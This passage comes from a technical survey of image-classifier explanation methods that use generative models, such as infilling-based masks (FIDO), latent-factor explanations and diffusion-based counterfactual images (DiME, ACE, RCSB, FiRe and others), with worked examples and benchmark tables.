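The class score s is the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), which is zero when the classifier gives the class a probability of one half. FIDO minimises one of these losses, averaged over random masks:

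- Deletion loss = s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels replaced)
- Supporting loss = −s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

The weight λ sets the penalty for each extra pixel. The paper prints the two penalties the other way round, which doesn't fit its convention that 0 marks a dropped pixel. As printed, its deletion loss would reward replacing the whole image.

An image with U pixels has 2ᵁ possible masks, far too many to try. FIDO therefore gives each pixel a keep-probability θ and adjusts these probabilities as follows:

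1. Set every keep-probability to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding independently for each pixel whether to keep it.
3. For each mask, let the generative model fill in the dropped pixels, given the ones that remain.
4. Run the classifier on the infilled images and compute the loss.
5. Shift the keep-probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2. Stop after 300 batches.

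With the supporting loss, the final keep-probabilities θ serve as the importance map, because only pixels that raise the score by more than the penalty for keeping them end up with high values. With the deletion loss, the map is 1 − θ.

For step 3, Chang and colleagues preferred an existing generative adversarial network (GAN) that fills gaps with texture matching the surroundings. In a GAN, a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

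Step 5 needs a gradient, but a mask value jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful slope. FIDO uses the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the jump with a steep, smooth curve:

z = σ( [log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(ε/(1 − ε))] / 0.1 ).

ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Dividing by the "temperature", 0.1, pushes most values of z close to 0 or 1. With θ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, z is 0.98. Because z varies smoothly with θ, the program can compute how a slightly higher keep-probability θ would change the loss. The gradients are slightly biased because the smooth curve only approximates the jump between 0 and 1.

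FIDO takes about a minute per image on a single graphics card. It also needs some of the smoothing that Fong and Vedaldi used. It learns the keep-probabilities on a 56 × 56 grid, enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels, and penalises differences between neighbours. Without the coarser grid, even the version with the GAN left small artifacts outside the object.

### One update with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the log-odds of the class are 5x₂ + 5x₃ + x₄ − 3. The original image has log-odds of 3.5, a probability of 0.97. All keep-probabilities are 0.5, the penalty weight λ is 0.5, and the search uses the supporting loss.

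The first mask keeps only pixel 1. The generative model receives this dark pixel and continues the background, giving every other pixel the value 0.2. The infilled image scores −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31, so the loss is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

Keeping a pixel changes the score by its weight times the difference between its original and infilled values. The net benefit of keeping it is this change minus the penalty of 0.5. The slope of z with respect to θ, averaged over the random number ε, is close to 1, so a gradient step of size 0.05 changes each keep-probability by about 0.05 times the net benefit.

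| Pixel | Original value | Infilled value | Score gained by keeping it | Net benefit | New keep-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.490 |

The real procedure averages over a batch of masks, because in a neural network the benefit of one pixel depends on which others remain. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps. The procedure also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps.

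Pixel 3 has the same weight as pixel 2 but now gets less credit, because the generative model would have put the same value there. Infilling is therefore still biased towards pixels that differ from their replacement, but a pixel now loses credit when its surroundings predict its value. This bias is easier to defend, since a predictable pixel adds little information. But the empty area that distinguishes a "1" from a "7" is also predictable, so infilling will usually give it no credit, whereas a targeted attack can.

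### How FIDO performed

Chang and colleagues compared the two losses on a ResNet and found more artifacts with the deletion loss, especially when the replacement was a plain average colour. They relate this to adversarial attacks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the deletion loss falls whenever the infilled image looks more like any of the 999 others. Many changes can cause this, including odd background patterns unrelated to the object. The supporting loss requires evidence for one particular class, which is harder to produce by accident. Chang and colleagues also suggest that background texture may be easier for the generative model to fill in. They used the supporting loss for the remaining experiments.

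In one test, Chang and colleagues used 1,971 ImageNet images with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. They measured how much of each map (the pixels with θ above 0.5) lay outside the box, and this share was smallest with the GAN. They treat the share as a measure of artifacts, but it also includes useful context. In a picture of a tench, a kind of fish, FIDO highlighted part of the surrounding net, which the classifier apparently used.

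Another test, on 1,533 correctly classified images, measured how many pixels had to be replaced, in order of importance, to lower the classifier's score by a given percentage. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest. The same GAN filled in the pixels during the test, which may have favoured this version, but FIDO with other context-based fillings also beat the versions with blur, random colours or an average colour.

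They also scored the maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the map fails to match a box drawn by a person. To compute the saliency metric, they cropped each image to the box around the map, enlarged the crop and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better, so a small crop that the classifier still recognises scores well. The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the table is another generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs an image from them.

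| Replacement used by FIDO | Localisation error (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training data | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN gives by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues reply that a compact map should not be expected to match a large hand-drawn box. This is reasonable, since a map that covers only a bird's head matches a box around the whole bird poorly. However, a box in the centre of every image that covers half its area scores 0.414 on the saliency metric without using the classifier, and only the version with the GAN does better.

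Chang and colleagues also checked whether the generative model alone produced the gain. They added the same GAN to the method of Fong and Vedaldi, which adjusts a single continuous mask and so needs a cutoff to decide which pixels to replace. On 1,000 images, this combination scored between 0.535 and 1.426 on the saliency metric, depending on the cutoff. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with the GAN. The improvement therefore depended on both the plausible content and the search over random masks.

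### Adding an infilling model to existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen used the same GAN, also known as DeepFill-v1, to replace the grey or blurred fillings in three existing methods. The first, occlusion, slides a grey patch across the image. The second, LIME, greys out random selections of patches of similar colour to get the data for its linear model. The third, MP2, is their own revision of Fong and Vedaldi's method, made because adding the GAN to the original had not made its maps more accurate. MP2 starts with an empty mask and blurs a little more of the image at each step, until the class probability falls to the level of a random guess.

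They tested the methods on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The table shows the ImageNet scores before and after the change, with FIDO for comparison. Lower is better for every score.

| Method | Localisation error | Deletion score | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
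| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| FIDO with the GAN | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Every score improves, though some only slightly. The deletion scores fall by 11 to 14%. This is the most persuasive gain, because the deletion test sets pixels to a constant colour and so doesn't favour maps made with the GAN. Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2 with infilling beat all other methods on deletion, but in their results LIME with infilling has the lowest score on both data sets.

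Infilling also made LIME's maps more consistent between runs. LIME selects patches at random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. In the 2019 preprint of the same paper, infilling raised the average similarity between runs with 150 patches from 0.163 to 0.371, on a scale where 1 means identical. For MP2, infilling barely changed the similarity between maps made with different mask sizes on that scale (from 0.476 to 0.479), but raised it on two other measures.

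The altered images suggest why infilling improved LIME. The classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's partly grey images as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom, whatever the original showed. The class probability was often near zero regardless of which patches were missing, so these images gave LIME little information. With infilling, the predicted classes were spread almost evenly. The sliding patch had a similar fault: even when the grey patch lay outside the box around the object, it changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an infilled patch.

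Agarwal and Nguyen also tested whether infilling really removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of the images with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with infilling and 4.4% with random noise. They conclude that infilling removes more evidence than blur or grey. By the same reasoning, noise would be better still, so accuracy alone can't show which method is best. Infilling's other advantage is that the result looks like a photograph without a bird.

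Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about which goal suits a generative model. The supporting goal keeps the object and replaces the background, which this GAN wasn't trained to do. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried it on pictures of birds, the new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. The deletion goal removes the object and continues the background, which is what the GAN was trained to do. MP2 with infilling pursues the deletion goal and beats FIDO on all three scores, but the two methods also search for masks differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of goal explains the better scores. Both sides may be right, since Chang and colleagues object to the deletion goal because of the classifier's weakness to odd patterns, while Agarwal and Nguyen object to the supporting goal because of the limits of a particular GAN.

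Generative models have since improved. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) measured how far LIME's altered images are from real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a classifier's internal responses to two sets of images. Filling patches with their average colour gave a distance of 30.5, DeepFill gave 56.5, and LaMa, a newer infilling network, gave 6.7. By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than those with plain patches of colour, so realism may not fully explain the gains that Agarwal and Nguyen found.

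LaMa introduced a new problem because it could reconstruct an object from the thin rim that LIME's patches often leave uncovered. In one picture, it restored three rose hips that the mask was meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening each patch by a few pixels, after which the rose hips disappeared. They report better explanations than with plain LIME or DeepFill. In one photograph of an adhesive bandage, the bandage ranked as the most important patch with their method, but not with any of eight replacement colours.

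Speed limits the choice of model. LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images for one explanation, so Lindl and colleagues rejected diffusion models, which produce better images but are too slow to generate that many. Infilling also suits some masks better than others. Cohen and colleagues found that their diffusion model worked poorly with scattered single pixels, so they used 16 × 16 blocks.

Plausible replacements are particularly useful in some fields, such as medical imaging. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that use infilling to remove tumours from scans or replace lesions with healthy tissue. The result resembles a healthy patient's scan, whereas covering the lesion with a grey square produces an image unlike any patient's scan.

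### Explaining with factors instead of regions

An importance map shows only where something matters. The pixels that distinguish a handwritten "3" from an "8" also show how thick and slanted the strokes are, and a map can't separate these properties. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues therefore explain a classifier through the latent factors (internal variables) of a generative model in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020). Changing one factor changes some aspect of the generated image, such as the slant of the strokes.

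They divide the factors into two groups. The factors α should change the classifier's output, while the factors β should capture everything else that varies in the data. A generator g turns both into an image, g(α, β), which then goes to the classifier. Training looks for the generator that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D.

I(α; Y) is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output Y, the amount by which knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. If a classifier sorts objects into red and blue, and both are equally common, a factor that sets the colour shares one bit of mutual information with the output, while a factor that sets only the shape shares none. D measures how closely the generated images match the real data. Without it, the generator could raise the mutual information by producing images that never occur.

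O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the explanations causal because a user can set α and observe the effect on the output. Mutual information normally measures only association, but they prove that it equals information flow, a measure of causal influence, when the factors are independent of one another and nothing else influences α, as in their model. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling choices.

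The user must choose the number of factors in each group and the weight λ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the generator for realism alone, with only β factors, and add factors until the realism stops improving. This fixes the total number.
2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, and raise λ until the realism is nearly back to its level in step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until another α factor no longer increases the mutual information, then use the settings from just before that point.

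O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first used a VAE as the generator to explain a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The procedure chose one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, without changing their thickness or slant. Changing the β factors altered the style but not the decision. For a network that classified 1s, 4s and 9s, raising one α factor gradually bent the left branch of a "4" until it closed into the loop of a "9".

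The next experiment used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, which a network classified with 95.2% accuracy. The procedure chose two α and four β factors. Giving an α factor a random value in each test image sharply reduced the network's accuracy, while doing the same to a β factor had almost no effect. The mutual information reached 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. By the paper's calculation, someone who knew only α could predict the network's decision at least 95% of the time. That figure is for generated images, so it applies to real ones only as far as the generator reproduces them.

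All of these images are small, grey and simple, but the generator's capacity still mattered. With 8 filters in each layer instead of 64, the factors still separated roughly as intended, but the generated clothes no longer looked much like the real ones.

### An objective without a distance

This method's objective contains neither a perturbation size nor a set of pixels, so it doesn't fit Fel and colleagues' description of it as a heuristic that optimises the robustness criteria. A factor scores well if it predicts the classifier's output across the whole data set, however much an image must change to alter the decision. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the method to score well on Robustness-S_r, and a poor score wouldn't show that it had failed.

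In the simple case of a linear classifier and data that vary equally in all directions, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the best single α factor changes the pixels in proportion to the classifier's weights. The smallest L2 perturbation has the same direction. For the earlier classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, both would change the three pixels in the ratio 3 : 4 : 12.

The connection fails when the data don't vary in this way. Suppose pixel 3 has the same value in every image, as a corner pixel might in a set of handwritten digits. A realistic generator must keep that value, so the best factor changes only pixels 1 and 2, in the ratio 3 : 4. With the earlier margin of 26, this factor must move an image a distance of 5.2 to reach the decision boundary, while an attack that can also change pixel 3 must move it only 2.

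O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention that one could also search over their factors for the smallest edit that changes the decision, but leave this to future work. Such a search would vary only a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Any altered image it found would still give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In the example, that bound could not fall below 5.2, however thorough the search, because the generator cannot produce the images that lie closer.

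## The case for editing the whole image realistically

Other researchers have searched for counterfactual images, which are realistic pictures close to the original that the classifier assigns to a different class. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues left this kind of search to future work. The researchers who have carried it out regard counterfactual images as the best explanations available.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, by Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie, gives the example of a photo booth that rejects a customer's ID photo. An importance map could mark the mouth, but the customer would still have to guess what was wrong with it. A counterfactual image could show the same face with the mouth closed. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images also serves as an importance map, because it shows where the picture had to change.

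Jeanneret and colleagues want the edit to be realistic because an unnatural image may change the classifier's decision just by being unnatural. Others prefer infilling to grey patches for the same reason.

### The objective and the usual scores

Most of these methods minimise some version of the same quantity. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write it as

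λ · L(f(x′), t) + D(x′, x),

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and t the target class. The loss L is small when the classifier f favours t, D measures the distance between the two images, and λ sets the balance. A search over all possible arrays of pixels would usually end in adversarial noise, so these methods use a generative model to keep the search among realistic images.

Researchers usually report four kinds of score:

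- The flip rate is the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- Distance scores compare each altered image with its original, either pixel by pixel or through the internal responses of another network.
- Realism scores are mostly versions of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in the previous section. Lower is better.
- Sparsity scores count unwanted changes. For faces, a separate network lists attributes such as glasses or a beard before and after the edit, and the score is the average number that changed.

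FID gives overly favorable scores to methods that change images only slightly, because most pixels in the altered images come straight from the originals. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore split the data in two, alter one half, and compare it with the other. They average the FID over ten such splits and call the result sFID.

Another common score, COUT, resembles the insertion score. The tester copies pixels from the altered image into the original, starting with those that differ most, and records the probabilities of the original and target classes. COUT is the area under the target class's curve minus the area under the original class's curve. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means a few pixels account for most of the change in the decision.

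Researchers have to read these scores together. A program that returned every image unaltered would have perfect scores for distance and sparsity but a flip rate of zero. Invisible adversarial noise could do well on all four kinds of score, so people still need to look at the pictures.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

The most direct way to minimise the objective is to run gradient steps on the generator's input. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the procedure. An encoder turns the image into a latent code z, a short list of numbers from which the generator g can rebuild it. The program then repeats the update

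z ← z + η · ∇f(g(z)),

where f is the score to be raised, the gradient is taken with respect to z, and η is the step size. It stops when the score reaches the desired value. This is an attack on the code instead of the pixels.

Most generators rebuild the original image only approximately, so some of the difference between the original and the edited version has nothing to do with the classifier. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, which use an invertible generator, so every image has exactly one code from which the generator can rebuild it without error.

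An invertible generator can produce any image, including adversarial noise, but a search over its codes tends to avoid such images because a step in the code changes the image mainly in directions in which the data vary. For example, if pixel 3 hardly varies in the training images, a generator might set x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ and x₃ = 0.1z₃. For the earlier classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, the gradient with respect to the code is then (3, 4, 1.2). A step along this gradient changes the pixels in the ratio 3 : 4 : 0.12, whereas an attack on the pixels changes them in the ratio 3 : 4 : 12. With the earlier margin of 26, the latent search reaches the decision boundary at a pixel distance of 4.92, compared with 2 for the attack, and leaves pixel 3 almost unchanged.

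*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the search with a formula. It first trains a linear classifier on the latent codes to imitate the real one. If w holds the weights of this imitation and v is the direction of one visual feature, the edit adds

−2(w·z / w·v) · v

to the code, which exactly reverses the sign of the linear score. With w·z = 3 and w·v = 0.5, for example, the code moves −12 units along v, and the score goes from 3 to −3. This needs no gradient search, but the guarantee holds only for the imitation. As with FIMAP, someone must check the result on the real classifier.

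### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises, and a network learns to predict ε. To create a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit one, it starts with a partly noised copy of the original, so that the general layout survives. The classifier can steer the edit if each denoising step also moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the target class's score.

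Most classifiers are trained only on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are of little use. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solves this problem with a method called DiME. Before each guided step, DiME runs the remaining denoising steps without guidance to obtain a clean image, and computes the classifier's gradient on that image. Its loss also penalises differences from the original image. If the finished image doesn't change the classifier's decision, DiME raises the weight of the classifier's loss and starts again.

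DiME is slow because of this nesting. With its usual starting point, 60 steps away from a clean image, it needs 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, which agrees with the figure of around 1,800 that Oueslati and colleagues give. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced a faster version, FastDiME, which estimates the clean image in one step by solving the mixing formula for x:

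estimated x = (x_t − √(1 − a) · predicted ε) / √a.

The estimate is good when there is little noise and poor when there is a lot. Suppose the network's noise prediction for a pixel is wrong by 0.1. With a = 0.64, the estimated pixel value is wrong by 0.1 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.075. With a = 0.04, it is wrong by 0.49, about half the range from black to white.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same estimate in their method, DVCE. They found that clean inputs were not enough to prevent adversarial noise. When an ordinary network guided the denoising, the picture hardly changed, yet the network assigned it to the target class with high confidence.

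DVCE's remedy, cone projection, adds a second classifier, made robust by adversarial training. At each step, DVCE computes the gradients of both classifiers. If the robust classifier's gradient lies within 30° of the ordinary one's, DVCE follows the robust gradient. Otherwise, it turns the robust gradient towards the ordinary one until they are 30° apart. If the two gradients are at right angles, for example, the resulting direction is 0.87 parts ordinary and 0.5 parts robust. A small step in this direction still raises the ordinary classifier's score, but the robust classifier also influences what the edit looks like.

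Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the L1.5 attack of Boreiko and colleagues and with their own adaptation of Blended Diffusion, an existing image-editing method. They used all three methods to explain the same robust classifier, so DVCE did not need the cone projection. Twenty people judged the images.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Average L2 size of the change | Judged to show meaningful features | Judged realistic | Judged subtle |
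|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 48 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| L1.5 attack | 25.6 | 26 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 108 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

DVCE made larger changes than the attack, but more people found meaningful features in them. The realism scores conflict, since Blended Diffusion has the worst FID but the most images that people considered realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic even if it did not show the target class.

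### ACE: an attack through a diffusion model

ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, combines an attack with a generative model. It uses PGD on the pixels, but places a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. One explanation takes the following steps:

1. Start with the original image as the current version x′.
2. Add a little noise to x′ and let the diffusion model remove it. For faces, ACE goes only 5 steps out of 50 towards pure noise, so the result F(x′) still shows the same person.
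3. Give F(x′) to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class.
4. Follow the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and every denoising step to the pixels of x′. Add the gradient of a penalty on the L1 or L2 distance from the original.
5. Change x′ by one PGD step. There is no maximum radius, because the penalty already discourages large changes. Repeat from step 2, for 50 rounds in total.
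6. Compare the result with the original, enlarge the areas of difference slightly, and keep those above a threshold as a mask.
7. Add noise to the result again and denoise it. At every step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

The attack minimises L(F(x′), t) + λ · D(x′, x), which is the usual objective with a filter added in front of the classifier. Fine-grained noise does little to lower the loss, because the diffusion model removes most of it before the classifier receives the image. A change must survive the denoising to lower the loss, and changes that survive tend to be visible features. The classifier's weights stay the same, so this method avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training would cause.

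The last two steps undo unneeded changes to the image. For example, denoising a face to add a smile may also alter the hair, which the mask then restores. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For the classifier's "smile" decision, these steps lowered the FID from 1.87 to 1.27 and the average number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94. The flip rate stayed at 99.8 to 99.9%. An explanation takes about 500 passes through the diffusion model, and ACE is 3.6 times faster than DiME.

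Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two patterns in ACE's edits using real photographs. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's decision changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. These were single demonstrations, but they are good evidence that the edits had revealed something about the classifier, because no generative model produced the test photographs.

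ACE did less well on ImageNet. With the L1 penalty, it changed the decision between zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) in only 47% of images. The L2 penalty raised this to 81%. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that ImageNet classifiers also use an object's surroundings, and consider it unsound to choose a target class without prior information.

### Deciding where the edit may go

A realistic edit can still be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier called it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered.

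ACE chooses its mask after the attack, whereas RCSB, the method of Sobieski and colleagues, fixes the region first. It runs integrated gradients, adds up the absolute importance values within small square cells, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover, say, 10% of the image. A generative model then fills in the region while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the target class. This model is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that is trained to turn a masked image directly into a complete one. The area outside the region therefore stays intact in every image the classifier receives. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also fixes small regions before editing.

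Users can draw the region to edit themselves. Sobieski and colleagues changed the classifier's decision from "cat" to "tiger" by editing only the paws, and separately by editing only the snout. In a picture of cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini changed the decision for the whole image.

Such results show that changing the region alone is enough to change the decision. They are only weak evidence that the classifier relied on that region for its original decision, because RCSB usually succeeds with arbitrary regions too. When Sobieski and colleagues paired images with random, irregular masks that covered 10 to 20% of the picture, RCSB still changed the decision in 88 to 97% of cases, depending on the classes.

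Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaskDiME* that a fixed mask can't follow an edit as it develops, for instance when a smile spreads to the cheeks. Their method recomputes the mask from the classifier's gradients at every denoising step, keeping the 5 or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients. A second, smaller mask inside the first limits which changes reach the clean image that the classifier receives. MaskDiME also replaces DiME's nested denoising with the one-step estimate, which makes it more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

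Guo and colleagues tested these parts separately on the "smile" decision. The one-step estimate alone ruined the images, giving an FID of 95.76, and had a flip rate of 55.2%. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% and lowered the FID to 15.94. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21 and the adaptive masks to 0.71, compared with 3.17 for the original DiME. Stronger guidance accounts for most of the drop from 95.76, but only the versions with adaptive masks had a better FID than DiME.

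On ImageNet, RCSB still produces the more realistic images by FID. The table gives results for two pairs of classes, with edits in both directions.

| Method | Zebra–sorrel, FID | Zebra–sorrel, flip rate | Cheetah–cougar, FID | Cheetah–cougar, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 | 0% | 268.2 | 0% |
| ACE with L2 | 67.7 | 81.0% | 74.1 | 95.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 57.8% | 46.9 | 99.0% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 99.7% | 37.4 | 100% |
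| RCSB | 8.0 | 94.7% | 17.2 | 100% |

The figures for ACE come from its original paper. The ImageNet flip rates there are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. FID depends on the number of images, as Sobieski and colleagues note, so part of ACE's disadvantage may come from its sample size. They ran DVCE themselves, which makes the comparison between DVCE and RCSB more reliable.

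### Refining at one noise level

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in the denoising sequence. Early on, when the image is very noisy, the classifier can cause large changes but can't control where they occur. By the time it can, near the end, little can still change. FiRe therefore adds a moderate amount of noise once and keeps the noise level fixed. In each of up to 15 rounds, a model trained for this purpose predicts the clean image in a single step, the classifier supplies a gradient, and FiRe adjusts the noisy image. Once a region enters the mask, it stays editable in later rounds so that half-finished changes don't disappear. FiRe stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

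The next table compares the methods on the "smile" decision for CelebA, using the figures that Zeng and colleagues collected.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Attributes changed (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 3.72 | 0.53 | 97.2% |
| ACE with L1 | 1.27 | 2.94 | 0.78 | 97.6% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 2.24 | 0.87 | 99.8% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 | 100% |
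| FiRe | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 100% |

FiRe changes the fewest attributes but has a low COUT, which Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to early stopping. A test on higher-resolution faces supports this explanation: without early stopping, COUT rose from 0.62 to 0.66, though FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47. The lower COUT matters little to anyone who wants the smallest sufficient change.

FiRe produced 1,000 explanations in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME. However, it needs a generative model trained for each data set, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards for CelebA, whereas several competing methods can use existing models. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images compared with MaskDiME, so it would need to produce nearly 100,000 explanations to make up for the training time alone.

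### Keeping the edit to causal features

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) restrict which features may change rather than which parts of the image. They criticize ACE for altering features that only correlate with the class. For example, when ACE made women's faces look older, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins, which the researchers attribute to the link between beards and age in pictures of men.

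Their method, CECAS, trains a VAE on the classifier's internal features and divides its factors into causal and spurious ones, much as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues separated α from β. A small additional classifier learns to predict the class from the spurious factors alone. CECAS then runs an attack like ACE's and penalizes any change in the additional classifier's output.

For "smile" on the higher-resolution faces of CelebA-HQ, Qiao and colleagues report a flip rate of 97.85% and an FID of 3.9, compared with 77.50% and 5.9 when they ran ACE themselves. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported a flip rate of at least 95% for ACE and an FID of 3.21 with the L1 penalty, so the advantage may depend on the settings.

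The more serious difficulty is that the restriction is meant to keep spurious features unchanged. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on such features. They found that a stronger penalty lowers the flip rate, and they take this as a sign that many flips had depended on spurious features. An engineer looking for faults needs to see those flips. If CECAS had been used to explain the shark classifier of Boreiko and colleagues, and had treated the cage bars as spurious, it would have tended to hide the fault. Its images are better suited to showing a person what to change in the world than to checking what the classifier has learned.

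### A classifier inside the generator

C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, builds a classifier into the diffusion model itself. In the middle of the denoising network, they insert a concept bottleneck, a layer that predicts named attributes such as "smiling" or "young" and passes them on to the rest of the network. The network is trained both to denoise images and to predict their attributes accurately. To make a counterfactual image, the user switches an attribute on or off, and the network denoises a partly noised copy of the original to match. A mask derived from gradients limits the edit, and the method pulls everything outside the mask back towards the original.

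Oueslati and colleagues used CelebA to compare C-VCE with a version of DVCE that edits latent codes. For "smiling", C-VCE's average L1 change was 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.44% of C-VCE's altered images, compared with 3.84% for the DVCE version. C-VCE's flip rate, measured with a separate classifier, was slightly lower, at 97.9% compared with 99.8%.

C-VCE is useful for testing a hypothesis that someone already has about a classifier. Suppose a company uses a smile classifier. C-VCE can make a realistic smiling version of a face, and the company can check whether its classifier changes its decision. If it does, the visible change was enough to change the decision for that face. By testing many faces, the company can learn which of the named attributes affect its classifier.

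But the company's classifier has little influence on the edit. In C-VCE's overview diagram, an external classifier supplies the gradients for the mask, so it can affect where the picture changes. The concept layer and the training data determine what appears there. C-VCE therefore doesn't look for the smallest change that would alter the company's classifier's decision, and it can't be expected to discover a cue that nobody has listed as a concept, such as a watermark.

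A failed edit is also hard to interpret. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for a beard on pictures of women, the separate classifier detected one in only 1.3% of C-VCE's images, compared with 74.8% for the DVCE version. C-VCE had learned that bearded women hardly occur in CelebA, and left the faces mostly as they were. They consider this faithful to the data. But someone studying the separate classifier can't learn from the 1.3% how it treats bearded women, because it received hardly any pictures of them.

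### From the altered image to an importance map

Doctors often want to know where a finding is, so a difference map can be more useful to them than the altered scan. Charachon, Cournède and colleagues, in *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions*, trained one classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and another to detect tumours in slices of brain scans. For each original image x, a generative model produced a similar image x_a that the classifier assigned to the opposite class. The simplest importance map is the absolute difference |x − x_a|.

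The generative model doesn't reproduce the scan perfectly, so this map also shows the model's errors. One remedy is to generate a second image, x_s, that stays in the original class, and to use |x_s − x_a| instead. Both generated images should contain similar errors, which largely cancel out in the subtraction.

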